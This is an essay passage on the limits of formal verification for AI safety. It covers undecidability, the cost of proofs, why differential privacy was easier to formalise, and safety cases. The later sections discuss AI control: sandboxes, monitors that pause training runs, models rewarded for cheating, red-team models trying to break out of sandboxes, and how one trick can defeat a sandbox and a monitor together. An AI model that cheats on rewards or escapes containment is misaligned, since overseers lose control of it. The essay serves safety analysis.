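Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. Andrew Dickson disputes this in his 2024 critique, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He notes that scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and compares the knowledge some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

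Current verification work often fills such gaps with another neural network. One test set in the competition concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image generator supplies those images, based on the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the images the generator can produce, and would not cover a flooded taxiway if the generator never produces one. Another test set concerns the stability of a small drone and uses a shallow network to approximate the drone's motion.

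Defenders have two main replies. A cautious world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as when the robot's designers assumed weak brakes. A monitor can also compare incoming observations with the model and raise an alarm when the two don't match. These measures help with risks that somebody can describe or measure in time, but not much with dangers that lie in how millions of people respond to what a chatbot tells them.

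*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might no longer hold if physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for a warehouse robot, because its designers are far more likely to make wrong assumptions about the warehouse floor than about physics.

### Undecidable in general

Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no program can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a dangerous command. Any program P that sends no commands can be turned into a new program that runs P and then sends the dangerous command. The new program sends the command if and only if P stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any such P stops,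 which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. Engineers don't need such a checker, because they can choose programs that are easy to prove safe and reject the rest. For example, no method can decide whether an arbitrary training program is private, but DP-SGD's clipping and noise make the proof short for any program that uses them correctly. The robot's monitor likewise rejects any action that fails its check, including some harmless ones.

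A single pass through a neural network is a fixed calculation that always ends, so a verifier could in principle settle any precise question about it. The difficulty is the time this would take. A verifier could not settle every such question about an agent that writes and runs its own programs, unless the agent's designers limit how long those programs can run and what they can do.

### The price of a proof

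Proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size, as Ammann acknowledges. Chip designers often formally verify smaller parts of a design but test the whole with random inputs. Defenders of provable safety accept that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence against their approach, but they expect these methods to become more worthwhile as AI systems get better at mathematics and at attacking software.

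There is good evidence that AI can do some of this work. Ammann cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on a system that writes formal proofs for olympiad-level mathematics problems. Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, under the direction of two researchers over about two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. The result is impressive, though one of the researchers is an expert who helps organise the competition, and Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques.

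Before anyone can prove something about a power grid or a chatbot, somebody has to write the statement to be proved, whereas an olympiad problem comes with a short statement that everyone accepts. A proof of the wrong statement is useless, however easy it was to produce. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become more common, so part of ARIA's programme aims to help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

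Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He argues that developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete with those who didn't. His objection would remain even if proofs took no effort, because people want AI for many tasks that nobody can specify.

### Why privacy was easier to formalise

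Differential privacy avoids most of these problems. The table compares it with the robot and with a chatbot that would provably never cause serious harm.

| | DP-SGD | Robot with a monitor | Harmless chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof must describe | two runs of one training program | the motion of one machine | effects on its users and everyone else |
| Outputs that count as bad | no definition needed | moving contact with an obstacle or person | no agreed definition |
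| Facts about the world | none, beyond properly random noise | braking, reaction time, walking speed | psychology, biology, economics and more |
| How designers enforce it | clipping and noise | blocking unsafe actions | no known method |

Differential privacy compares training runs with and without Jane Smith's record, so a proof involves only the training program, whose every step the developers wrote. Proving instead that a model never reveals anything harmful about her would require defining harm and predicting what an insurer or an employer might do with each answer.

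Differential privacy is also simpler to enforce than a guarantee about a whole system's behaviour. Clipping caps each record's influence by design, much as a maximum speed limits a robot. There is no similar cap on the harm a system's words can do, since a one-word answer to a medical question can be fatal.

The definition of differential privacy became tractable partly by excluding widely repeated secrets and conclusions about whole populations from its protection. A safety guarantee designed the same way would have similar gaps. Even if developers proved that a chatbot's answers barely depend on any single training document, the chatbot might still give dangerous advice that it learned from thousands of them.

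### Safety cases

AI companies have turned to safety cases, which can use proofs but do not require them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a safety case, but insist that it include quantitative guarantees.

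On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They followed a July test in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts: developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in secure test environments called sandboxes, and monitor them closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

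OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow. The guidelines do not cover models in use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully follows them, but doubts that they would be enough.

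OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company no longer relies on sandboxes alone, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for now. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find.

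Such an argument depends heavily on whether the layers of protection fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n attempts, they fail together at most once in n² attempts. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one attempt in 1,000 and fail independently, together they miss one in a million. But if one attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats both, the rate of joint failure is about 100 times higher, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

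A proof about the sandbox could strengthen part of this argument. Engineers designed the sandbox's software, so they can specify its behaviour far more precisely than a model's. seL4 has shown that verified software can withstand determined attackers. The proof would cover only the routes that the specification forbids. If the engineers deliberately give an agent access to a store of saved web pages, they still have to find out what the agent can do with those pages.
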